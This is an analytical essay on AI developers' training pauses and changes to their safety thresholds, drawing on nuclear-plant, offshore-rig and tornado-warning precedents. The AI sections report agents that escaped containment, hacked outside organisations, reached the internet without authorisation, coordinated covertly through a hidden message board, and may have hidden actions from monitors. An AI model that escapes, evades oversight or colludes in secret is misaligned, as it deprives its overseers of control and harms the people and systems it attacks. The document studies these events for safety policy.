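To show this, Babcock & Wilcox looked at 47 past disturbances and found that the pressure always rose less than 60 psi after the reactor tripped. The relief valve was set to open 150 psi above the 2,300 psi trip point, and moving the trip back to 2,355 psi still left a gap of 95 psi. The company then simulated the trip many times, allowing for errors in the instruments and settings, and found that the valve would open about once in 100,000 high-pressure trips, well within the NRC's limit of 1 in 20.

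*Basis for Raising Arming Threshold for Anticipatory Reactor Trip on Turbine Trip* (Tally and Weimer, 1986) reports 52 reactor trips that followed a turbine trip from 1980 to 1984. Twelve began at or below 40 percent power, where the reactor could often have reduced its output and kept running. Even if 30 percent of attempts to do so failed, each reactor would have only about 0.1 more high-pressure trips a year, and the relief valve would open almost exactly as often as before.

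The owners got their thresholds raised, but this is weak evidence that commercial pressure makes plants less safe. The settings had been tightened in response to an accident, and several years of data then showed that the reactors had margin to spare. The NRC also expected that fewer trips would improve safety, because each trip places demands on other safety systems. The main weakness in the case for raising the thresholds is that the manufacturer did the analysis for the owners, who stood to benefit. The NRC reviewed it and asked to be told about any significant deviation once the plants had more experience with the new settings.

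AI developers may be in a similar position. A threshold that a developer sets soon after an incident could be too strict in places, and relaxing it later wouldn't by itself show that the developer had given in to commercial pressure. It would matter a lot whether the developer had evidence comparable to the 47 disturbances.

### Delays, exceptions and less testing

Owners of Westinghouse reactors set up a similar program in June 1985, after an industry group called for fewer unnecessary trips. *Westinghouse owner's group trip reduction accomplishments* describes their interest in "economic benefits, as well as plant reliability and safety". *Protection system modifications in Westinghouse pressurized water reactors* reports that about 40 percent of automatic trips at these plants between 1979 and 1985 involved the feedwater system, which supplies water to the steam generators. The owners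 therefore looked for spare margin in the trip that stops the reactor when that water runs low.

Miranda, LaMuro and McHugh (1987), in *Steam Generator Low Water Level Protection System Modifications to Reduce Feedwater-Related Trips*, proposed delaying the low-water trip by about four minutes at reduced power. The delay would apply only below about 10 percent power if several steam generators were low on water, but could apply at up to about half power, depending on the plant, if only one was low. NRC staff asked whether a delay might force open safety valves that would otherwise have stayed shut, and the engineers answered that it would not. The Watts Bar plant in Tennessee later calculated its own trip delays in an analysis filed with the NRC.

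Other studies went further. Chao, Layman and Vine (1987), in *Reducing Scram Frequency by Modifying Reactor Setpoints for a Westinghouse Four-Loop Plant*, found that a plant did not need the low-water trip at 50 percent power or less. An earlier account of this work, *Reducing scrams by modifying reactor setpoints for a Westinghouse four-loop plant*, states that the aim was to "relax or eliminate" setpoints without violating safety limits. *Safety analyses using RETRAN-02 with relaxed trip setpoints on Combustion Engineering reactors* reports acceptable results with three looser settings on a third reactor design. These studies assessed whether the changes would be safe and don't show how many plants made them.

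A delay that depends on power isn't quite the same as a looser setting, because it bases the trip on both power and water level, as a better detector would. At low power the reactor produces less heat, so low water is less urgent. Some setpoints on Canada's CANDU reactors already vary with power for similar reasons. An AI developer could likewise set different thresholds for a model in a sealed test environment and the same model with internet access, which would remove some false pauses without much added risk.

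The tradeoff was plainer when the nuclear industry reduced safety testing, accepting a little more of one danger to get fewer false alarms. In 1983, owners of Westinghouse reactors asked to test the reactor trip system less often and to change how long parts of it could be out of service. Testing can itself cause a trip, as it helped to do at Indian Point. The NRC accepted the proposal with limitations. The NRC's *Issue 112* predicted fewer inadvertent trips, but also a trip system that was slightly less likely to work and a higher risk of a core melt after a failure to shut down.

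### Most of the improvement came from elsewhere

US reactors had more than 500 scrams (rapid shutdowns) in 1985 and about 50 in fiscal year 2007, according to the NRC's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident*. The decline had started earlier. A profile from PNNL, a US national laboratory, puts the 1980 rate at 7.3 automatic scrams per plant for every 7,000 hours of operation. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Nuclear Plants Get High Marks* (1996) reports that scrams had fallen by almost 90 percent by 1995.

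Looser settings can explain only a small part of the fall in trips. The two changes at Babcock & Wilcox reactors were together expected to prevent about 10 percent of trips, and the NRC did not accept them until 1986, when the national rate was already falling. Teams from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body that promotes safe operation, visited plants that rarely had scrams to see what they did differently. *Reducing the frequency of scrams in US nuclear power plants* describes the resulting list of more than 100 changes to design, operation, training, testing and maintenance. The design changes were mainly meant to make feedwater, turbine and electrical equipment more reliable. Owners of boiling water reactors also began by exchanging operating experience, then added design studies and maintenance workshops in 1986, according to *Reducing boiling water reactor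 scram frequency*.

These plants mostly removed the causes of trips and left the alarm unchanged. The equivalent for an AI developer is to have safeguards ready before a model crosses the threshold.

It is harder to tell whether the looser settings caused any missed trips. The NRC's count of significant events, which include degraded safety equipment and shutdowns with complications, fell from almost 2.5 per plant in 1985 to 0.1 in 2007. That drop would be surprising if the industry had sacrificed much safety for uptime. But plants changed in many other ways over those years, and a missed trip that leads to a serious accident is so rare that two decades without one would not prove much.

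### When a scram looks like a failure

As scrams became rarer, some people in the industry started to worry that operators would avoid necessary ones. In September 1989, INPO's president, Zack Pate, complained in a letter to the NRC that its staff were using scram counts to pressure plants. The letter appears in Taylor (1989), *Response to INPO Letter Regarding the Use of Performance Indicators*. INPO had reviewed 61 recent NRC assessments of plants and found that 37 mentioned the number of unplanned automatic scrams. Where the number seemed high, the assessments typically stated or implied that the plant should reduce it.

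Pate feared that operators would see any scram as a mark against them and so hesitate to stop the reactor by hand. Technicians might also adjust their instruments less cautiously. INPO had itself encouraged plants to reduce unnecessary scrams, but for this reason it refused to publish counts of manual ones. According to the letter, some state regulators were considering tying a utility's permitted rate of return to performance figures, or starting to do so, which would have given operators' decisions a direct commercial cost.

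The evidence that this had happened was thin. According to Pate, operators had been slow to scram the reactor in several events since early 1988, and the NRC had been emphasizing scram trends at most of the plants involved. He conceded that nobody could attribute the delays directly to this pressure. INPO also represented the companies the NRC was criticizing, so it had its own reasons to want the counts to stop. NRC staff mostly disagreed with the letter and said its examples did not show widespread misuse, but they planned to issue clearer guidance.

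Pate's better-documented example concerned maintenance at one plant, where NRC regional staff had pressed for a smaller backlog of repair orders and workers became reluctant to report defects. INPO's inspectors then found that an exceptionally large share of defects was missing from the repair system. Publishing a count of an AI developer's false pauses could cause the same problem, because the easiest way to lower the count is to pause less.

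### The alarm on Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, gas from a runaway well spread across the deck of Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico. The rig exploded, killing 11 of the crew. In July, Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, told federal investigators that its general alarm had been set to "inhibited". Claims Journal (2010) quotes him as saying that managers didn't want people "woke up at three o'clock in the morning from false alarms". The alarm had been inhibited for a year, according to PBS NewsHour's *Oil Rig Alarm System Was Disabled Before Explosion, Technician Says* (2010).

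The US Coast Guard's official investigation (2011) repeats the explanation. According to a passage quoted in gCaptain's *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW*, it was standard practice to set certain gas detectors to report gas to a control panel without sounding an alarm, to avoid waking sleeping crew members. The passage attributes this to Williams, the chief electronics technician, so the official account of the motive seems to rest largely on his word.

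The "inhibited" setting only stopped the system from waking everyone automatically. gCaptain's *Critical Alarms*, which defends the practice, points out that the detectors still worked and that the alarm still sounded for the people on watch on the bridge. Some detectors were also in places where false alarms were to be expected, such as a welding shop. With two people on watch, the crew could reasonably think that a person would make a better decision than the automatic system.

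The arrangement still failed to protect the crew. In October 2011, Coast Guard Vice Admiral Brian Salerno told Congress that "bypassed hydrocarbon gas alarms and automatic shutdown systems" may have made the disaster worse, along with poor maintenance and gaps in training. He identified the loss of well control as the trigger, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *JIT found possible operating lapses on Macondo rig, panel told*. A general alarm would not have prevented the blowout, but it might have given people more time to escape or shut down the engines.

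The rig's crew put a human decision between the gas detectors and the general alarm, without raising the level of gas at which the detectors responded. An AI developer could make a similar change to a monitor that automatically pauses training, by having it send warnings to a dashboard instead. The published threshold would stay the same, and outsiders would probably not find out.

### What repeated false alarms do to people

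Tornado warnings provide better data on how people respond to false alarms, because the United States issues so many of them. A study of US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 compared casualties in areas with different false-alarm ratios, the share of warnings not followed by a tornado. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher and expected injuries 14 to 32 percent higher, with other factors held constant. The effect was consistent across different areas and periods used to calculate the ratio.

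This effect is large, but the evidence isn't experimental. Places with many false alarms might also differ in ways the model missed, such as how easily people can reach shelter. A second study helps a little because it looked at behavior instead of casualties. A county's actual false-alarm rate predicted how people responded to warnings, but not what they believed the rate to be. Whether a household had a plan also mattered to how people responded. People defined false alarms very differently, and they may have been reacting to experience they couldn't have put into numbers.

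These studies are a reason to count lost credibility among the harms of a false AI pause. The tornado figures don't apply directly to AI developers, because their staff can investigate a warning in a way that a family in a storm can't. But staff also know what a pause costs their employer, which gives them another reason to doubt the alarm.

The effect of false shutdowns probably depends on how much of the response is automatic. A relay responds to its hundredth false signal the same way as its first, so frustration at a reactor leads to pressure to change the setpoint, which the owners could not do without the NRC's approval. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for monitor flags leaves more to human judgment, and after many false positives staff may need much less evidence to decide that the next flag is also false.

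## What have pauses cost AI developers so far?

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, for about 25 days in total. The direct costs it has disclosed look modest, partly because researchers found other uses for much of the computing power. Developers' greatest fear is losing ground to rivals. On a leading index of AI capability, 25 days of progress amounts to one or two points, too little to separate from everything else that affected the race that autumn. But both pauses were short, so they are a poor guide to the effects of a pause of several months.

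### The first pause, July and August

OpenAI had already tried a smaller pause, stopping internal use of a long-running model after monitoring revealed unsafe behavior that its tests had missed. By July 22 it had restored limited access, according to Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*. The pause deprived OpenAI's staff of a valuable tool, which they had used for mathematical research, including work that disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry.

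The first training pause, a two-week halt to reinforcement learning, followed the break-in at Hugging Face. On July 20, OpenAI discovered that its agents had also compromised the company's own research systems. OpenAI shut down a service that training depended on, then restored it with heavy restrictions.

On August 7, the finding that Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking led to further restrictions. Many Astra workloads stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure research environments, starting with safety and alignment work.

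Judging by the dates, the break-in caused the two-week halt, not Astra's abilities, though OpenAI discussed the pause and the Astra finding together in its August 18 announcement. A two-week halt that began in late July would have been over, or nearly over, by August 7. The finding about Astra prolonged and tightened restrictions already in place.

For some work, the halt lasted much longer than two weeks. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 18 and restarted on August 28. If the run had been on hold since July 20, it lost 39 days. On September 1, the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

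### The second pause, September

The second halt began on September 20, after a research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in OpenAI's network controls and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them, and running them with tools. Training resumed 11 days later, on October 1.

Press reports gave different impressions of what caused the pause. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), an Associated Press story, put the decision "just hours after" OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites. But OpenAI attributed the pause to the September 20 incident in a technical report published the same day, September 25, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026). OpenAI gave the same cause again on October 23, according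 to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026).

The accounts are consistent if the pause was already five days old when OpenAI announced it. One of OpenAI's safety leads wrote at the time that running the most capable models "remains stopped", which suggests the halt had begun earlier. The incidents on government websites dated from the summer, so they would have been an odd reason for a sudden stop in late September. The Associated Press was right about when the announcement came, but the order of events doesn't show that one caused the other.

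The large run that OpenAI had restarted in August presumably stopped again with the rest. OpenAI decided to scrap the run behind the September incident and start over with better alignment training, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). If this was the same large run, OpenAI lost up to 23 days of earlier training plus the 11 days of the pause.

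| What stopped | Trigger | How long |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Break-in at Hugging Face | Two weeks, starting in late July |
| Astra work that fell short of the new security rules | Finding of August 7 | Varied by workload |
| The largest reinforcement learning run | Break-in, then the Astra finding | Until August 28, so up to 39 days |
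| Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | Unauthorized internet access on September 20 | 11 days |

### Where the computing power went

The best data on the cost comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which tracks how the company divided its chips among models. After July 20, the computing power used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their work inside the new restrictions. Astra-class models still ran some experiments between July 20 and August 6, but most of that computing power went to testing the security improvements.

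In the week after the August 7 restrictions, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, while the amount allocated to other models rose by 17.2 percent, making up for about 85 percent of the decrease. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing power in the workloads OpenAI analyzed, and that the total fell by only about 2 percent.

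This is probably because the July shutdown affected the environment that all the training runs used, while the August rules applied mainly to one class of models. When only Astra was restricted, researchers could give its chips to other projects. OpenAI says its staff also described doing this, but one week of data can't rule out that those projects would have grown anyway.

A narrow pause costs less when other models can substitute for the paused one, but it also slows the developer less. Other models kept improving while Astra was paused. That was a good outcome if the danger came only from Astra, but if it came from the general pace of research, the August restrictions probably did little to reduce it. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any month since tracking began in January 2025, although the company also had much more computing power by then.

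### What idle chips would cost

OpenAI's data on substitution is in percentages, so estimating a dollar cost requires some assumptions. Suppose a developer has 100,000 advanced chips that it could rent out for $3 an hour each. Leaving them all idle would cost $7.2 million a day, or $180 million over 25 days. If researchers found other uses for 85 percent of the chips, as they did with Astra's share after August 7, the unused chip time would be worth $27 million.

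The true cost would be somewhere between those two figures, because the replacement work is probably worth less than the work on Astra. Researchers had presumably given Astra the chips because they expected more from it. Both figures also scale with the number of chips idled, so a pause affecting 300,000 would cost three times as much.

The September pause probably left less room for substitution, since it covered all of the most capable models at once. But OpenAI used some of the time to have its models attack its own defenses. *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this exercise used hundreds of billions of tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes). At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, 500 billion tokens would cost $5 million, which is less than the cost of leaving the chips above idle for a day.

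Investigating the break-in was similarly cheap. Experts told Fortune in early August that its computing power had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, not counting staff time. Most of the expense isn't a cost of pausing, since OpenAI would have needed to investigate the break-in anyway.

### Monitoring may cost more than the pauses

To restart training, OpenAI had to monitor its models much more closely. It estimates that this adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. A developer with a fixed supply of chips would therefore use about one sixth of it for monitoring.

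Over a year, that equals losing 61 days of the monitored work. After about five months, the loss would exceed that from a complete stoppage of 25 days. This comparison covers only inference. Training also uses computing power to update the model, so the overhead would be a smaller share of a whole training run. OpenAI also notes that the overhead varies substantially between workloads.

The lasting costs may therefore matter more to a developer than the pause itself. OpenAI's phrase "great cost and delays" refers to meeting its new security standards, which includes engineering work that would have been expensive even without a halt. The phrase also comes from a safety announcement, where a company has some reason to make its sacrifices sound large.

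OpenAI accepted another lasting restriction after the September pause. Its most advanced models now train with a stored copy of the web instead of the live internet, and Constantin reports that this rule will stay until better safeguards are in place. The restriction could make the models worse at tasks that depend on current information, or make training more awkward, but these effects are still guesses.

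### Did OpenAI fall behind?

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests of AI models into a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026 it reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the score rises about one point every 25 days. If the largest run lost 39 days in the first pause and 11 in the second, its 50-day delay equals about two points of progress.

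The top scores changed quickly that autumn. GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, held the record at 169 until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9. Epoch AI scored Fable at 174 in *The Epoch Brief* of November 11. On November 17, it reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable.

OpenAI held the record for about two months with the model it had delayed, then spent at most eight days in second place. Fable's five-point lead over the original Astra equaled more than four months of progress at the usual rate, so the pauses alone can't explain it. But they could explain the eight days in second place. If each day of pausing delayed GPT-6.2 Astra by a day, OpenAI would have released it by about October 23 without the pauses, more than two weeks before Fable.

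That calculation probably overstates the delay, because much of OpenAI's research continued during the pauses. But using the usual rate of progress may understate the loss. The best score rose from 169 to 174 in only 67 days, and at that pace 25 days of progress would add almost two points. However, two scores from different companies are a weak basis for a trend, and an index doesn't measure whether customers noticed the difference.

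The loss could also grow over time, because a halt that takes away the strongest agents slows work on the next model. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were getting 3.1 workdays of effort from AI agents for every workday of their own. Staff could presumably fall back on older models, but outsiders can't tell how much that slowed them.

Rivals were somewhat affected too. Anthropic, whose agents had also escaped from a test environment and hacked three organizations, cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations on October 9. If similar incidents force every leading developer to slow down, each loses less ground to the others, even without an agreement between them.

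### Why revenue doesn't settle the question

Although both pauses fell almost entirely between July and September, comparing OpenAI's third-quarter revenue with Anthropic's couldn't show whether the pauses caused any difference in the companies' growth.

One problem is that a training pause would mostly reduce revenue in later quarters. Another is that Astra launched in the third quarter and could easily have brought in more money than the pauses lost.

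The cost of the pauses is also hard to measure because they came with bad news. A customer who left OpenAI in September might equally have been tired of waiting for a better model or worried by the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to BNN Bloomberg. If the break-in drove customers away, the lost business is a cost of the missed danger, and a pause that reassured customers might have reduced it. Anthropic's growth wouldn't show how much business OpenAI had lost by pausing, because Anthropic had new models of its own to sell.

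Models go out of date so quickly that a release pause can use up much of a product's best selling period, which gives developers a real reason to worry. Astra was OpenAI's best model for about 75 days before GPT-6.2 Astra replaced it. If the safety work delayed Astra by four weeks without delaying its successor, it took away more than a quarter of the time Astra could have been the flagship. Four weeks is an assumption, because OpenAI has said only that it delayed parts of Astra's development and release. The lost sales would also depend on how many customers were content with the older models.

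### What OpenAI found while training was stopped

During the September pause, teams of OpenAI's strongest agents tried to get online, cross internal security boundaries and pass messages between tasks that were supposed to be separate. They found previously unknown flaws, and some agents escaped from the virtual machines meant to contain them. OpenAI fixed the flaws and sent patches to several open-source projects, including the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers.

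It also found that a bug in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, could let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli's developers had fixed the bug in February without realizing it was a security risk, but they didn't release a new version until OpenAI told them about the danger.

Many of the people who benefit from these repairs will never pay OpenAI anything, so in the earlier formula the repairs add much more to society's gain from a pause than to the developer's. This slightly widens the gap between the social and private thresholds, as does the harm that falls on outsiders.

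The repairs are also relevant to whether the September pause was a false alarm. A model had already got online without being asked, and the tests confirmed that other ways out existed. OpenAI had asked its agents to break out in those tests, so their success doesn't prove that a model in training would have done the same. Even so, this was stronger evidence of danger than OpenAI had in August, when it restricted Astra because it could not rule out a certain level of ability.

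Still, a developer doesn't always have to stop training to find such flaws. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, though the reviewers had not verified the fixes. Pausing has the added benefit that no powerful model is running inside the system while the flaws remain.

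The effect of the first pause is harder to judge. The September incident came only a month after OpenAI described its new security measures, and Kahn concludes that the measures were insufficient. But OpenAI's monitoring seems to have worked much better. Before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had been cooperating for months through a message board that staff didn't know about. In September the monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later.

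The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. So detection improved much more than response. The incidents also differed greatly in scale, since the September one involved a single agent, and part of the improvement may have been luck.

### Trust, publicity and cover

A pause can earn a developer some goodwill. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, the blogger thezvi wrote that OpenAI had "done a good thing" by pausing internal use of a model to build safeguards and by describing the problem in detail. He was much less happy about how the model had behaved. Such goodwill could matter to customers and regulators, but there is no good way to put a dollar value on it.

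OpenAI's record on disclosure probably limits the benefit. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* describes another incident that the company did not reveal promptly. Outsiders could reasonably credit OpenAI for stopping and still doubt that they were hearing about every occasion when it should have stopped.

Some also suspect that pauses are good advertising. *GPT 6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a blog post, calls the Critical label "an admission and an advertisement at the same time", because customers don't reject products for being too powerful. It points out that Anthropic put a comparably powerful model, Mythos, in a lower risk category of its own framework. A frightening label may therefore reflect how the company defined its categories as much as what the model can do.

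If this is right, publicity reduces the net cost of a pause and lowers the private threshold for pausing. That could be useful, since other commercial pressures raise the threshold. But the publicity comes from being seen to pause, so a developer could get most of it from a short, narrow halt that leaves the main danger in place. Such a halt can cost little. OpenAI's figures show that when it restricted Astra in August, the total computing power used for the affected kinds of work barely changed.

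A company could also use a pause to excuse a project that was already late or to distract from bad news. The September announcement partly fits this, as it came on the same day as the disclosures about government websites and shared the headlines with them. But OpenAI had stopped the work five days earlier, and a company that mainly wanted credit would probably have said so at once. The announcement was also embarrassing because it revealed that the new controls had failed. It is therefore unlikely that OpenAI invented the pause for show, though it may still have chosen when to announce it.

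### Measured costs and feared ones

Most of the firm figures are for computing power. Estimates for idle chips and lost competitive position depend on assumptions, and there is no figure for the permanent loss of customers, which could be the largest loss.

| Cost | Size | Kind of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing power lost after the August 7 restrictions | About 2% of the analyzed workloads in the first week | Derived from OpenAI's measurements |
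| Monitoring | About 20% of the inference compute it covers | OpenAI's estimate |
| Investigating the break-in | $4–15 million in computing power | Outside experts' estimate |
| Idle chips over 25 days | $27–180 million per 100,000 chips | Calculated from an assumed rental price |
| Lost capability | One or two index points | Extrapolated from Epoch AI's scores |
| Lost customers and a lasting loss of position | Unknown | Feared |

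This difference affects where a developer sets its threshold. Suppose a pause of a few weeks costs $0.5 billion, a high figure for the direct costs above unless the pause idles several hundred thousand chips. If the developer would bear $50 billion of the harm from a missed pause, as in the earlier example, it should pause once the chance of danger reaches about 1 percent. The private threshold in that example was 16.7 percent because a release pause of a few months cost the developer $10 billion, mostly in business lost to rivals.

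Most of the pressure to set a high threshold comes from fear of losses, and OpenAI's pauses were too short to show whether those losses would occur. The fear could still be justified, particularly for a developer that holds back a finished model while its rivals release theirs. Developers may also tend to pause when pausing is cheap, in which case the pauses they skipped would have cost more than the ones that happened.

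## Have developers raised their thresholds or the proof they demand?

Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause in February 2026. Since April 2025, OpenAI has reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. Both changes make pauses less likely, mostly by tying the companies' promises to what rivals do and only occasionally by raising the capability level that counts as dangerous. Over the same period, both companies added safeguards on evidence that fell well short of proof. Developers seem willing to act on weak evidence when the response costs little or is narrow, but much less willing when the response is a full pause.

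### Anthropic's original promise

Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

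The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers every revision since then. These are the changes that matter most for pausing:

| Date | Change | Likely effect on pauses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | A model that can replicate itself autonomously triggers more testing, not stricter safeguards | Fewer |
| October 2024 | Anthropic must argue that a model is well short of a threshold, instead of relying on preset tests | More |
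| October 2024 | Six months between full rounds of testing instead of three | Fewer |
| May 2025 | The ASL-3 security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Fewer |
| February 2026 | Commitments to delay depend on what rivals do | Fewer |
| May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons | Unclear |
| July 2026 | The threshold for automated research requires overall AI progress to speed up | Fewer |

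The change to the replication threshold is the clearest case of a developer raising a threshold. Anthropic chose the original threshold while it was still working out what the threats were, and later decided that the abilities it covered didn't call for ASL-3 safeguards. That decision may well be right. But Anthropic's summary of the change contains no data comparable to what Babcock & Wilcox had from analyzing 47 disturbances before it asked to relax its reactor settings.

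The same revision lowered the proof needed to act. Anthropic now had to make a positive case that a model was far enough from a threshold, so ambiguous results could trigger safeguards. Anthropic also had practical reasons to test less often. It had found that the three-month schedule put frequency ahead of quality. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admits that one round of tests finished three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.

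The timing of the May 2025 change looks worse. Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in the same month that it first put ASL-3 into effect, just before the stricter version would have applied. It argued, reasonably, that the biological danger came from large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model, and that a few disloyal employees would hardly affect that danger.

### A promise that depends on rivals

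Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The most demanding safeguards are now recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" them unilaterally.

Anthropic's remaining commitments to delay are in an appendix about competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment ends if Anthropic stops believing it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards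 are at least as good as theirs. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will try to match it but won't necessarily delay.

Anthropic has promised to delay only where it would lose little ground to rivals. It has made no such promise for when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when a pause would be most expensive for Anthropic and might do the least good.

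The standard of proof has changed too. Under the old policy, doubt about a model could be a reason to hold it back. The commitment in the appendix applies only when Anthropic has clear or strong evidence about its rivals, so doubt about them releases it from the commitment. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to judge its rivals.

The argument about rivals belongs in the cost formula, because harm that would happen anyway doesn't count toward the benefit of pausing. If rivals in the earlier invented example would cause 90 percent of the harm even if the developer paused, the social threshold rises from 0.2 to about 2 percent and the private threshold from 16.7 to 67 percent. Competition therefore gives even a public-spirited developer a reason to pause less, and a self-interested one a much larger reason, but readers can't tell from a policy's wording which kind of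 developer wrote it.

Anthropic did make it harder to quietly cite the risk from rivals as a reason to continue. If it relies on this argument, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with theirs. When the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission, must also approve. Anthropic has also promised to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks, even if they add little to the total risk.

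### Small revisions to the new thresholds

Anthropic revised the new policy four times between April and July 2026. The first revision made clear that Anthropic could still pause when the appendix didn't require it to, and Anthropic described this as a clarification, not a change of substance. Under the current text, Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" development or deployment in those cases, which is weaker than a commitment to pause.

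The threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons became easier to cross in one way and harder in another. In February, it covered models that could significantly help a well-supported team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Since May, damage comparable to that of COVID-19 has been enough, but the model must be able to replace the scarce experts such a team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic estimates that perhaps hundreds of these experts exist worldwide. A model that helped an existing expert work much faster might have crossed the old threshold without crossing the new one.

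The threshold for automated AI research rose more clearly. In February, a model crossed it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. The July version requires either that Anthropic's models be able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or that overall AI progress double in speed, plausibly because of automation, with further acceleration likely.

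The second test leaves out a case that might worry some people. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the pace of AI progress, but AI systems doing research made up the difference. Progress would be twice as fast as it would have been without them, but no faster than before the shortage. Anthropic considered this kind of case and decided not to count it, because it wants the threshold to capture a runaway acceleration. That makes sense as a definition, but it means AI could be doing a very large share of the research before the threshold applies.

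Doubling the pace is also a demanding standard. If effective computing power grows 9-fold in a normal year, it would grow about 81-fold in a year at double the pace, in Anthropic's example. Making each researcher twice as productive would probably fall well short of that.

### Anthropic's reasons and the objections

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite besides competition. Capability thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

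Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. But its uncertainty weakened the public case, and it saw US politics moving toward competitiveness and growth. Some later safeguards also looked impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND that found that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

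The commercial cost of pausing alone was also part of the reasoning. Semafor quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member described the new approach as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". These remarks don't show that Anthropic changed the policy to protect its revenue, since losing ground to careless rivals could also make the world less safe.

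In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defends the rewrite. He writes that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies, although many people assumed it was. He says the aims included encouraging agreement about the risks and setting practices that regulators could later adopt as a minimum. If political will proved weak, those practices might be the best available.

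This answers the charge that Anthropic abandoned its main purpose, but a promise can affect behavior even if nobody hopes to carry it out. Borrowers would behave differently if banks couldn't seize their houses, even though banks don't lend for that purpose. Anthropic says the old policy led it to build better filters for dangerous biological requests. The possibility of having to hold back a model was presumably part of the reason.

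Critics also object that other people had relied on the promise. thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke commitments that had influenced important decisions. A harsher conclusion is that a promise was never a real commitment if the company drops it when it becomes costly. That seems partly right, because although Anthropic dropped the promise before it had to pause, it could already see that keeping it might become very expensive, and a commitment is supposed to hold in those circumstances.

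Anthropic could have kept the promise but defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it would always comply. It says it rejected that option because loose definitions would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Because it retreated openly instead, outsiders can at least see what has changed.

### OpenAI's exception for rivals

OpenAI had added its own exception ten months earlier. According to Fortune (2025), the company had previously said it would not release any model above "medium" risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 requires sufficient safeguards before the release of a model with High capability, and also during the development of a model with Critical capability. The old and new limits are hard to compare because the new one depends on how good the safeguards are.

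In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune reported that safety experts disagreed about the update and that several praised OpenAI for publishing it.

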